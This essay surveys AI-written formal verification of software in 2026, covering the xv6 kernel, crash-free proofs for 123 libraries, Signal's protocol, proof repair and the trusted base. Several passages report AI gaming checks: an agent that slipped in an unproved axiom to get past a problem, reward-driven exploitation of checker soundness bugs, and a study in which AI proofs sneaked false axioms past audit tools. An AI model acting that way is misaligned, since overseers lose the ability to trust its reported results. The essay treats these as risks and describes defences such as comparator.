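In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the two best methods for finding bugs were code review and informal proof. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that a program is correct, and each gap in the argument points to a possible bug. No checker examines the argument. On 21 known bugs, review found 11 and informal proof found 8, a difference too small to mean much. When the researchers told the model which invariants the code should satisfy, informal proof found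 all 21.

This result fits Category Labs' experience that a precise statement of what should be true helps more than a general request to find mistakes. But it probably overstates the benefit for new code, where somebody has to work out the invariants without knowing the bugs. The researchers already knew about the 21 bugs, and an invariant that a known bug violates partly reveals that bug.

Informal proof can still find faults that people have missed for years. Faisal reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to prove a basic guarantee of the Rust language, Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that read memory after the computer had freed it for other uses. Rust's compiler had wrongly allowed this for more than seven years.

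For everyday software, these results favour starting with the simple methods, which are quick and find many faults. A pump manufacturer would have to worry about the faults those methods miss.

### The case for testing

In December 2025 Keles published a post called *Test, don't (just) verify*. Keles's November 2026 follow-up argues that testing has an advantage people often overlook. When a test finds a bug, anyone can run the same input and see the failure. A formal proof supports a claim about all inputs, but that claim depends on definitions and models that are hard for people to check, and an error in any of them could make the proof worthless.

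Keles also thinks some parts of a program suit proof much better than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, since both have a precise job, and a user interface to the car's seat, since no formula defines a comfortable seat. One can prove particular facts about an interface, but not that it is correct overall. Keles therefore wants people to name the proved properties instead of calling whole programs "formally verified."

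A commenter called zipy124 replied in the Hacker News thread on *Test, Don't (Just) Verify* that learning verification helps even programmers who never write a proof. Thinking about loop invariants makes code easier to reason about and helps people write better tests. Many programmers already use a simple form of verification, because some languages check programs before they run for errors such as text where a number should go.

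In *agentic testing*, Luu says that formal methods have had more hype than good testing techniques and suggests, as a plausible guess, that AI companies may have trained their agents in formal methods and neglected testing. If so, comparisons between AI-written proofs and AI-written tests could understate how well testing can work.

A bug report is easier to check than a theorem, as Keles says, but it can only show that a fault exists. A pump manufacturer needs evidence that the pump never exceeds the limit. More or better tests make that claim more credible but don't prove it. Testing can still help with the weakness Keles identifies, by showing whether the definitions behind a proof match the real program.

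Python has no precise written definition, so in *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated CPython functions into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The proofs led to 418 bug reports about a program that millions of people had been using for decades. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

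## What proofs cost now that AI writes them

The usual example of how much work formal verification used to take is seL4, the kernel that Kleppmann cited. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 220 working days a year, that is 4,400 person-days, or about half a day per line of C. At that rate, proving the forty-line change to the infusion pump would take 20 person-days. The CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

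The first AI agents reduced this labour but still needed a lot of help. Galois found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a human "project manager" to guide it. According to Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company spent four person-weeks on its proof about Monad's transaction fees in July 2025, when agents were much less effective than they are now. Three larger projects from 2026 give a better idea of current costs.

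### An operating-system kernel in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching that wasn't designed with verification in mind. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. They worked with many Claude Code agents at once, which wrote the proofs in Rocq.

They proved their main theorem about the exact bytes that the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If a user types `echo hello world`, the theorem guarantees that the computer can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This is a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee that the computer prints anything. Even so, the proof has to cover eight processor cores running at once, interrupts at any moment, a disk that writes directly into memory, and power cuts.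 They also showed that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that a power cut can't leave the stored files in an inconsistent state.

The work revealed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, and two more in the hardware model and the tool that translates it into Lean. For example, the search program `grep` silently stopped when it reached a line of 1,023 characters or more. Another bug could make the kernel lose track of a file's storage until the next restart if one process deleted a file just as another created one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a fix for this, but it was unlike anything else in the file system and they worried that it might break something. They added it to the public version of xv6 after proving the kernel correct with the fix.

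The project took 102 days, including the time to build the logical framework from scratch. The finished development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,000 of these, for example by converting the compiled kernel into Rocq data, and the agents wrote the other 1.27 million. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many were simple requests, such as to finish one function's proof, but in the longer ones the researchers specified designs or rejected an agent's proposal. Together the prompts contain about three times as much text as the paper. These counts are slightly low because about 9% of the session records are missing.

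Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several servers. The subscriptions had a flat price, so a company that paid by the token might get a much larger bill. The agents read 174 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), nearly all of which the provider had stored from earlier requests. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, the reading alone would cost about $17,000, still far less than 20 person-years of salaries.

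If both researchers worked full time on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or about 0.03 person-days (about 15 minutes) per line. seL4 took about four hours per line, roughly 16 times as much labour.

This comparison is rough, partly because the researchers probably didn't work full time on every day of the project. The two teams also proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the code does what a complete abstract description says, but their kernel runs on one core and mostly can't be interrupted, and their proof doesn't cover direct writes to memory by devices. The xv6 proof covers those difficulties, as well as several user programs that aren't part of the 6,657 lines. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on a logic called Iris and an official model of the processor, both of which other people had developed.

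Few teams could have designed the framework that the agents used, so an ordinary company might not do as well. Zeldovich is also one of the fifteen authors named in Anthropic's report on the 123 libraries, so this trial of Anthropic's product was not entirely independent. But the proofs are public, and anyone can run them through the checker.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem proved a simpler property, the absence of crashes and memory errors, for many more programs. They turned 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries into theorems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

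Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, an average of 750,000 per entry point. For one entry point with 391 lines of C, it wrote 630,000 lines of proof.

| Code | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| xv6, agent-written proofs only | 6,657 | 1.27 million | 190 |
| One library entry point | 391 | 630,000 | 1,600 |

A proof seventy times as long for each line of code would have been prohibitively expensive for people to write, but when AI writes the proof, its length is a poor guide to its cost. Proofs about compiled programs are long because they have to deal with individual machine instructions, and agents also write in a longer style. A human expert would often use a single command that makes Rocq search for a large step of the proof. The xv6 agents spelled out many such steps in full, because Rocq could then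 check them faster. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent translate the whole development into Lean, the Lean version was about half as long.

Anthropic and Theorem could cover so many libraries because nobody had to write a new specification for each one. The fuzz tests already existed, and "does not crash" means the same thing for an image reader as for a compression library. People had to define that property once, along with a model of the processor and the operating system, and could then have Claude write the proofs. The method therefore takes little human work per program for general properties that many programs share. It wouldn't help much with the pump's dose limit, because a pump can deliver ten times the right dose without crashing.

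### Signal in four weeks

Google DeepMind applied its AlphaProof Code system to the encryption in the messaging app Signal. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the system's agents had verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The proofs cover a small test program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains.

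Five people worked on the proof of Signal's encryption protocol for four weeks, or at most about 100 working days in total. This was harder in one respect than proving that a program doesn't crash, because someone had to state what it means for a message to be secure. Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, describes the work as cooperation between people and AI.

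Reports of the proof's length differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri give "over three million lines" of Lean, EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million, and *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives more than six million. The larger figures may include lines that the developers left out. The xv6 development similarly has either 1.27 or 1.6 million lines, depending on whether one counts the generated files. "More than three million" is the safest figure because it comes from the developers and is true on either count.

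### A program that AI built and proved by itself

Kaashoek and Zeldovich together typed about 60 prompts a day. In May 2026, another project used no prompts after the initial requirements. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an AI system build an interpreter for RISC-V, an open processor design. This program imitates a RISC-V processor by carrying out its 47 basic instructions.

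First, an agent turned the written requirements into a plan that listed the data types, the functions and the properties to prove. Other agents then wrote the functions and proofs in Rocq. Whenever Rocq rejected something, the system sent the error and the unfinished part of the proof back to the agent responsible. Finally, a tool translated the accepted functions into C++, and the system connected them to ordinary code for input and output.

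One of the 47 instructions makes the processor jump to another part of a program and save the address to return to. The agents specified how to calculate the new address, which return address to save, and that the lowest bit of the new address must be zero. They also specified that nothing else changes, including memory and all other registers (the processor's small internal stores). Without that last condition, an interpreter could satisfy its specification while corrupting unrelated data.

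The system finished in 30 minutes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, which became 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests that a language model had generated for it, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs. These tests also exercised the translation into C++ and the surrounding code, which the proofs don't cover.

A version of the system that used Dafny instead of Rocq failed to finish its proofs in the same time. Fang and Xiong think this is because Rocq shows what remains to be proved after a failed attempt, whereas Dafny's solver often timed out. Their explanation is plausible, but a single run with each tool isn't enough to establish it.

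This task suited AI unusually well. The official manual defines exactly what each instruction does, each instruction is a short calculation, and no two things happen at once. The requirements for a pump are seldom so exact. When a requirement leaves a technical choice open, such as the size of a number, Fang and Xiong's system asks the user and waits for the answer. It might ask whether "deliver" includes an extra dose that the nurse triggers by hand, but only if it detected the ambiguity.

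Results on small programs also suggest that finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code, given correct specifications, produced programs with valid proofs for 87.5% of CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean.

### Repairing proofs after a change

A company that changes its software every week has to repair its proofs every week too. These repairs could easily cost more than the first proof, especially if the proof is about the compiled program. A small edit to xv6's C code can move functions to new addresses throughout the kernel, which breaks every proof that mentions one of those addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to fix all these proofs after each recompilation.

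They updated the proofs to a new version of the code 26 times and could measure the effort for 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The quickest took two minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had added a check to the C code, which changed the specification as well as the addresses. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, less than 2% of the agents' total running time. The agents also wrote scripts that made later updates easier.

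Airbus had already found that much of the saving from proofs came during maintenance, but most of its proofs covered single functions, and a tool could redo them automatically. The xv6 figures suggest that AI can also make maintenance affordable for a whole system, at least when the specification stays the same.

Running the checker also takes time. A full build of the xv6 proofs took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and agents spent a substantial part of their time waiting for Rocq. The researchers kept an agent busy finding and speeding up slow proofs. The Lean version checked about five times as fast. When one researcher switched the project to it, the other noticed little difference except the speed.

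Memory can also be a limit. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a cryptographic library in C with a machine-checked security proof, developed on a computer whose 64 gigabytes of memory were often enough for only one agent to run Rocq at a time. It also argues that no cryptographic library in real use should depend on one company's AI model to maintain its proofs, but had not yet tested whether freely downloadable models could do it. A pump manufacturer has reason to worry about this too, because hospitals may use a pump for many years, and by then the model that wrote its proofs may be unavailable.

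### How a proof can make changes faster

If agents can repair proofs quickly, a company can also use a proof to improve its code. One example is lean-zip, the Lean compression library from the first section. Ten agents built and proved it on their own, according to *Who Watches the Watchers*, and agents later made it faster.

The theorem that decompression restores the original file stays the same while the code changes. Suppose an agent replaces a loop that handles one byte at a time with a loop that handles eight. A reviewer would normally check what happens at the end of a file whose length isn't a multiple of eight. Here the proof fails unless the agent handles that case correctly, so nobody needs to read the new loop to find out whether it damages files. Someone still has to measure speed, memory use and compressed file size, since the theorem doesn't limit any of these.

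Proofs could also shorten the wait for other changes by making some optimisations safe to accept without review. In the queue model, changes spend an average of two days in review when 9.5 arrive each day and reviewers can handle 10. If one change in ten were such an optimisation, only 8.55 a day would need review, and the average would fall to 0.7 days.

Such a change can skip review only if the theorem covers everything the reviewer would have checked. That is nearly true of a compression library. For the pump, a theorem about the dose limit would let an agent rewrite the rate calculation without review, but somebody would still have to check that the alarm sounds and that nurses can read the screen.

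### What people still do

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were effective at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but "not at all good" at choosing abstractions, which let a proof ignore detail. For instance, a proof about the pump should mention the selected drug, not the bytes of memory that store the drug's code number.

At first, the agents verifying xv6's file system described every function in terms of individual disk blocks. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them describe files, directories and the tree that connects them instead.

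Agents also struggled to plan. Several times, when the researchers asked for a large change, an agent spent days adding theorems and cases without getting any closer to a proof. Once, an agent failed to notice a bug in the kernel, changed the code, and added an unproved axiom to get around the problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that each time, they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves. They stopped the agent, threw away its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts.

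Some of this planning may soon be automatic too. One agent had been stuck for about two days on the part of the kernel that keeps recently used disk blocks in memory. A second agent reviewed its designs and found deep problems, and a third found more. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proofs in two hours. When the researchers weren't sure about a specification, they also had an agent try to prove it, and the places where the attempt failed showed them cases they had overlooked.

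Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work. To prove the theorem about `echo`, the researchers had to strengthen their descriptions of what the kernel guarantees to programs. They discovered the weaknesses one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour. Writing new proofs needed little supervision.

Succinct had a similar experience with the VEIL project. Writing the definitions and theorem statements was "the main human bottleneck" and harder than writing the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and people had to compare every line with the original design. The team spent most of its time revising the definitions until they were clear enough to compare.

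The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was far larger than the xv6 proof but needed much less human direction. Claude produced about six billion output tokens, about 25 times the recorded total for xv6, while a researcher occasionally suggested which part to do next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which others. But Claude had a published proof to follow and a statement that mathematicians had already agreed on, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to work out both the statement and the proof for xv6.

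### The new slowest stage

AI can now write proofs for real software, as the argument's fourth premise requires. How much time this saves depends on how much human work each proof still needs.

Suppose the new pump feature in the 100-day project has 1,000 lines of code, and that a proof could replace 30 of the 50 days of verification. At seL4's rate, the proof would take about 500 person-days, so the company would be right to keep testing. At xv6's rate, it would take about 31, so the project would take about as long as before if one person did the proof. The company would save time on later versions, because agents could repair the proof in hours and without it the company would have to repeat its tests.

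The xv6 rate is probably too high for this feature, since it includes the work of building a new framework and of writing proofs about eight cores at once. A team that could reuse an existing framework might need 10 days for people to write the specification and plan the proof, and 2 days for agents to complete the proof. Both figures are guesses. With them, the project would take 82 days, a speedup of 1.22. If AI also wrote the code ten times as fast, it would take 68.5 days, a speedup of 1.46.

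Even if the agents then found proofs instantly, that would save only 2 more days, whereas halving the time people spend on the specification and the plan would save 5.

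## What a proof takes for granted

A proof checker saves people from having to read a proof, but they still have to trust the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof's conclusion to hold in practice. It includes the checker itself, the mathematical descriptions of numbers and machines that the theorem uses, and any software or hardware that the proof assumes will work. People have found faults in each of these parts, sometimes in programs that already had a proof.

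### Numbers that don't fit

Binary search takes about ten lines of code. The program keeps track of the lowest and highest positions in the sorted list where the wanted number could be, and looks halfway between them:

mid = (low + high) / 2

In *Programming Pearls* (1986), the computer scientist Jon Bentley used binary search to show how to argue that a program is correct. Joshua Bloch later based the version in Java's standard library on Bentley's. In 2006, Bloch reported on Google's research blog that both versions had a bug. It had been in Java for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

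The sum low + high can be too large to store. Java keeps positions as 32-bit numbers, the largest of which is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.4 billion, the true sum is 2.6 billion, but the computer wraps round and stores −1,694,967,296. Half of that is −847,483,648, so the program tries to read a position that doesn't exist. This can happen only in lists with more than about a billion entries, which hardly any computer could hold when Bentley wrote the book. The program can instead calculate low + (high − low) / 2, which gives the same midpoint without the large sum.

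Bentley's argument holds for mathematical whole numbers, which have no maximum. Lean's natural numbers and Dafny's ordinary integers have no maximum either, so if the theorem used them, even a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of the faulty formula. If the theorem used 32-bit numbers, the proof would fail at the step where low + high has to fit in 32 bits. Verus makes the programmer prove that every such sum fits.

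### The model of the processor

A proof about machine code needs a mathematical description of what each instruction does. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official description of a processor core from RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V design. During the proof, they found an error in how this description handled page tables. A processor uses these tables to find where each program's data sits in physical memory, and a kernel relies on them to keep programs out of each other's memory.

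If the description of the processor is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real processor. The researchers corrected this fault and used the corrected version. They also found a fault in the tool that translates the description into Lean, which could have introduced errors even if the description was correct.

They had to write the rest of the machine model themselves, including the shared memory, the disk controller and power failures. Far fewer people have examined these parts than the official description, so they are more likely to contain undiscovered mistakes. Engineers can test such a model by running the same programs on it and on real chips. A fault in a widely used model undermines every proof that relies on it, but it only has to be fixed once.

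### The compiler

Anyone who proves something about source code also has to trust the compiler. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study of Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

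CompCert, the compiler with its own proof of correctness, did much better. The team spent about six years of processor time on it and found no errors in the proved stages that optimise a program, where other compilers had many. The faults they found were outside the proof. Some were in the part that reads the C code, which had no proof at the time. Another arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have even though its proof was valid. The next tool in the chain rejected that instruction.

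### The code around the proof

Few programs have a proof for every part. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. In such systems, several computers have to agree on the same data. Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the proved protocols that the computers use to reach agreement. In one system, a server that crashed while writing its log could leave a half-finished entry that stopped it from restarting. In another, the verification tool could report success when the solver had crashed.

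The two faults in lean-zip, the Lean compression library, follow the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation from the library so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code had a proof and give up. Claude then attacked the library with 16 fuzzers at once. One fault was in the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and the program used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash.

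The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can then write far past the end of a 23-byte space. Like Bloch's bug, this is an integer overflow, and every user of lean-zip had to trust the code that contained it.

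Customers may not know which parts of a product a proof covers. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) gives one side of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen published a reply about what formal verification can and can't do. Gunton describes a milder case. In October 2025 the company Succinct announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that lets one computer show others that it ran a program correctly. The proofs established strong properties, but only for certain parts, and reviewers later found gaps that weren't among the known limitations.

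### The checker

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A soundness bug can let through a false statement, and one false statement is enough to prove anything. Suppose a bug let someone prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so every number is zero. The amount of drug already given, the next dose and the daily limit are then all zero, so the limiter's theorem, given + result ≤ LIMIT, can be proved even for a pump that ignores the limit.

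*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that in 2026 Lean's kernel accepted several invalid proofs written by AI, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao called this period the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". DeMillo and Lipton are hostile to formal verification and rely on other people's reports of these events. The most troubling detail they give is that a second checker, Nanoda, missed the errors because it had similar blind spots. De Moura has argued that a Lean proof has no single point of failure, partly because independent checkers can verify it, but two checkers give much less protection if their programmers made the same mistake.

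A person trying to prove a theorem is unlikely to stumble on a soundness bug, but an AI that tries thousands of approaches and gets a reward whenever the checker accepts one is much more likely to. Recovering from such a bug takes little work, though. After the developers fix the checker, anyone can recheck the old proofs, and only those that depended on the bug should fail.

An AI can also mislead people even if the kernel is correct. Lean has a command that accepts a compiled program's output as a step in a proof, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. DeMillo and Lipton cite a study from Apart Research in which AI-written proofs got false axioms and unverified code past the commands people use to audit proofs.

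Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator to guard against such tricks. The user writes a short file with the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the AI supplies its proof in a separate file. Comparator processes the AI's file in a sandbox so that the file can't tamper with anything else. It then confirms that the AI proved exactly the user's statement, with the same definitions, and used no axiom outside the list. Finally, it has the kernel check the proof from the beginning. According to Keles, comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. It can still accept an invalid proof if the kernel has a bug, and it can't check whether the user wrote the right statement.

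### Memory that changes by itself

Even when the model is correct, a chip may not behave as its designers intended. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can change data it has no access to. Reading certain rows of a memory chip very rapidly can cause electrical interference that flips bits in neighbouring rows. They flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google used the effect, known as Rowhammer, to alter a page table and take control of a Linux computer.

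The xv6 theorem guarantees that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. In its model, memory changes only when a processor or device writes to it. On a chip prone to Rowhammer, a user program could corrupt the kernel without contradicting the theorem.

### Proving the compiled program

One way to reduce the trusted base is to prove the theorem about the compiled program (the binary) instead of its source code. In 2009, seL4 had a proof about its C code. The team later extended the proof to the binary. Its research group, Trustworthy Systems, explains that users therefore no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker, the tool that joins the compiled pieces. The largest AI-written proofs of 2026 were about binaries from the start.

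| Part of the trusted base | Proof about source code | Proof about the binary |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the programming language | Trusted | Not needed |
| Compiler and linker | Trusted | Not needed |
| Mathematical model of the processor | Not needed | Trusted |
| The actual hardware | Trusted | Trusted |
| Proof checker | Trusted | Trusted |
| Statement of the theorem | Trusted | Trusted |

A binary proof therefore adds one item and removes two. This is usually a good exchange because an instruction such as "add these two numbers" is easier to describe exactly than the rules of C. One model of a processor also works for programs in every language. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the checker and the model only have to be built once and can then be used for many programs.

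Binary proofs also partly address the risk of a malicious compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how a compiler could secretly add a back door to a program whose source code looked innocent. DeMillo and Lipton cite this as evidence that everyone has to trust some software they haven't inspected. But a binary proof covers the compiled bytes, including any back door the compiler added, so the proof fails if the back door violates the specification. Thompson's trick could still work on the proof checker, which is also compiled, but an attacker would have to corrupt every checker that people use, including those built with a different compiler.

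The part that people must review can still be large. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that their 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. If a reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, a rather optimistic guess for mathematics of this kind, reading the trusted lines once would take 130 hours, or about three working weeks. Much of the processor model should be reusable for other programs on the same type of chip. But Keles thinks binary proofs solve only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux also need to be checked.

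### What the 2026 theorems leave out

The teams behind the large 2026 proofs state the proofs' limits fairly openly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that the xv6 proof doesn't cover liveness, which means that every program keeps making progress, or non-interference, which means that one program can't learn another's secrets. The proof shows that a program can't damage the kernel's memory, but a program might still learn something about a password from the time the kernel takes to answer a request. Ruling out such leaks is harder, because a leak can't be seen in a single run. The proof would have to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that the other program sees the same thing in both.

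Their memory model is also stricter than the RISC-V standard. Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a flag to announce it. In the model, no other core can see the new flag before the message is in memory. The standard permits chips that make the flag visible first, unless the program includes an instruction to prevent this. The theorem doesn't apply to such chips.

Even on a suitable chip, the theorem allows any output after the user overwrites the shell, the program that reads typed commands. The kernel must still protect itself.

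Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover RISC-V programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs smaller than 64 MB. EconoTimes adds that the model gives each program a fixed amount of memory. Leip notes that Anthropic acknowledges most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. Those binaries are different, so the theorems don't apply to them. The proofs still provide a good deal of evidence about the source code, since many memory errors would appear on any processor. But they don't rule out an error that only an x86 compiler introduces, or one that occurs only when two tasks use a library at once.

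Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, with its partner V12, has started on x86. Ordinary x86 programs are much harder to verify, partly because of the start-up code that runs before the programmer's own. A simple C program on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as its RISC-V counterpart. The text-comparison routine that the team had to verify has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. The team's first theorem covers every run of a small program, but it assumes the test machine's exact processor and allows the program to crash during start-up.

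The Signal proof has two parts. The first, which cryptographers call symbolic, assumes perfect cryptography, so an attacker without the key learns nothing about the contents of an encrypted message. The second, more realistic part allows the attacker to be any reasonably fast program, which might guess a key by luck. It shows that breaking Signal's messages would require breaking one of the mathematical building blocks they rely on. Cryptographers believe these building blocks are hard to break but haven't proved it. According to EconoTimes, the second part covers only attackers with conventional computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the initial key exchange against a future quantum computer.

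*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what else the proof leaves out: group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). Key generation is a serious omission, because perfect encryption is useless if an attacker can guess the key. Between 2006 and 2008, a small change to OpenSSL in the Debian version of Linux left so little randomness that each type of key had only about 32,768 possible values. Attackers could try them all, and a proof about the encryption wouldn't have stopped them.

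### Can anyone prove something about a physical machine?

Some critics think these gaps reflect a mistake about what proof is. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished between a program as a mathematical object and a program as something that makes a physical machine act. One can prove what an abstract machine will do, because its behaviour is whatever its definition specifies, but only observation can provide evidence of what a physical machine will do. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what happens when a real computer runs a program.

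Fetzer was right about this, and Rowhammer is a good example. But his conclusion barely weakens the case for formal verification. Structural engineers also calculate with idealised beams, and their calculations are still useful. The pump's proof shows that if the processor follows the model and the motor turns at the speed the software commands, the patient never gets more than the limit. If a patient does get too much, at least one of those conditions was false, and the engineers know to check them. Without the proof, the fault could also be in the code.

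The objection is stronger against advertising. Keles wants people to name the properties they proved and also list what they trusted, much as DO-333 already requires in aviation.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Mathematicians often make mistakes, so a published proof alone doesn't make a theorem reliable. People come to trust the theorem because others read the proof, look for errors, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will do any of this for them. The three concluded that such proofs would never earn the same trust.

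The usual reply, which Kleppmann shares, is that the checker makes reading the proofs unnecessary. This is convincing for the proofs themselves. Mathematicians relied on colleagues to find errors because they had no machine to do it, and a checker is as reliable on a long proof as on a short one. But *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that people misread the 1979 paper if they think proof assistants refuted it. The 1979 paper's central claim was that trust comes from readers, not that mechanical checking would fail.

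Software still needs readers, but they should read the trusted base. CompCert and seL4 earned their reputations partly in the way the 1979 paper describes, as reviewers examined the definitions, other teams built on them, and people found and fixed mistakes. Keles worries that AI has overwhelmed this process. By Keles's rough guess, AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and the number of experts who can judge the definitions hasn't grown nearly as fast. Human review would then be a bottleneck again, though reviewers would have far fewer lines to read than the code and proofs contain.

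DeMillo and Lipton renewed their criticism in November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. They argue that an unreadable proof provides only one bit of information, whether the checker accepted it, and that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true. Mathematicians may have good reason to be disappointed, but a pump manufacturer mostly wants to know whether the checker accepted the proof. Understanding also matters to the manufacturer, for instance when someone has to change the pump, but engineers can get it from the specification and the code.

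They also claim that formal provers will always fail on interesting problems, because people never finish correcting the definitions. This is hard to reconcile with xv6, Signal and the 123 libraries. The proofs there were finished, and the definitions, though imperfect, were good enough to expose real bugs.

DeMillo and Lipton's warning about a "single point of collapse" is more persuasive. If thousands of proofs depend on the same library of definitions, one mistake there can invalidate them all, and the more proofs people generate without reading them, the longer the mistake may go unnoticed. They suggest that an AI company choose one result and send somebody to a meeting of mathematicians to present it, defend the definitions and answer questions. An aviation authority could ask the same of a company that wants to replace tests with a proof.

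### Claims about the world outside the computer

Some researchers hope to use formal verification for much more than software. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should make only DNA that has been proven safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that nobody knows enough biology to state such a theorem, let alone prove it. Any proof would need a mathematical model of how DNA affects the human body, and someone would then have to show that the model was accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

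Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs with random inputs, broadly favours using AI to write verified software but objects to theorems whose truth depends on parts of the world that nobody can describe precisely. Defenders of the more ambitious proposals reply that many useful guarantees are narrower. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that its software refuses to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof would need a precise list and matching rule, but no model of the human body. It would not protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

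Formal methods have mostly been used to prove such narrow claims. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for faults in the software's logic. It couldn't establish that the parachute would open or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down.

Similarly, a proof can show that the infusion pump's software never commands a rate above the stored limit. To show that the patient never receives fluid faster than that, the manufacturer also has to measure how much the motor delivers with new and old tubing, and with a full battery and a nearly empty one.

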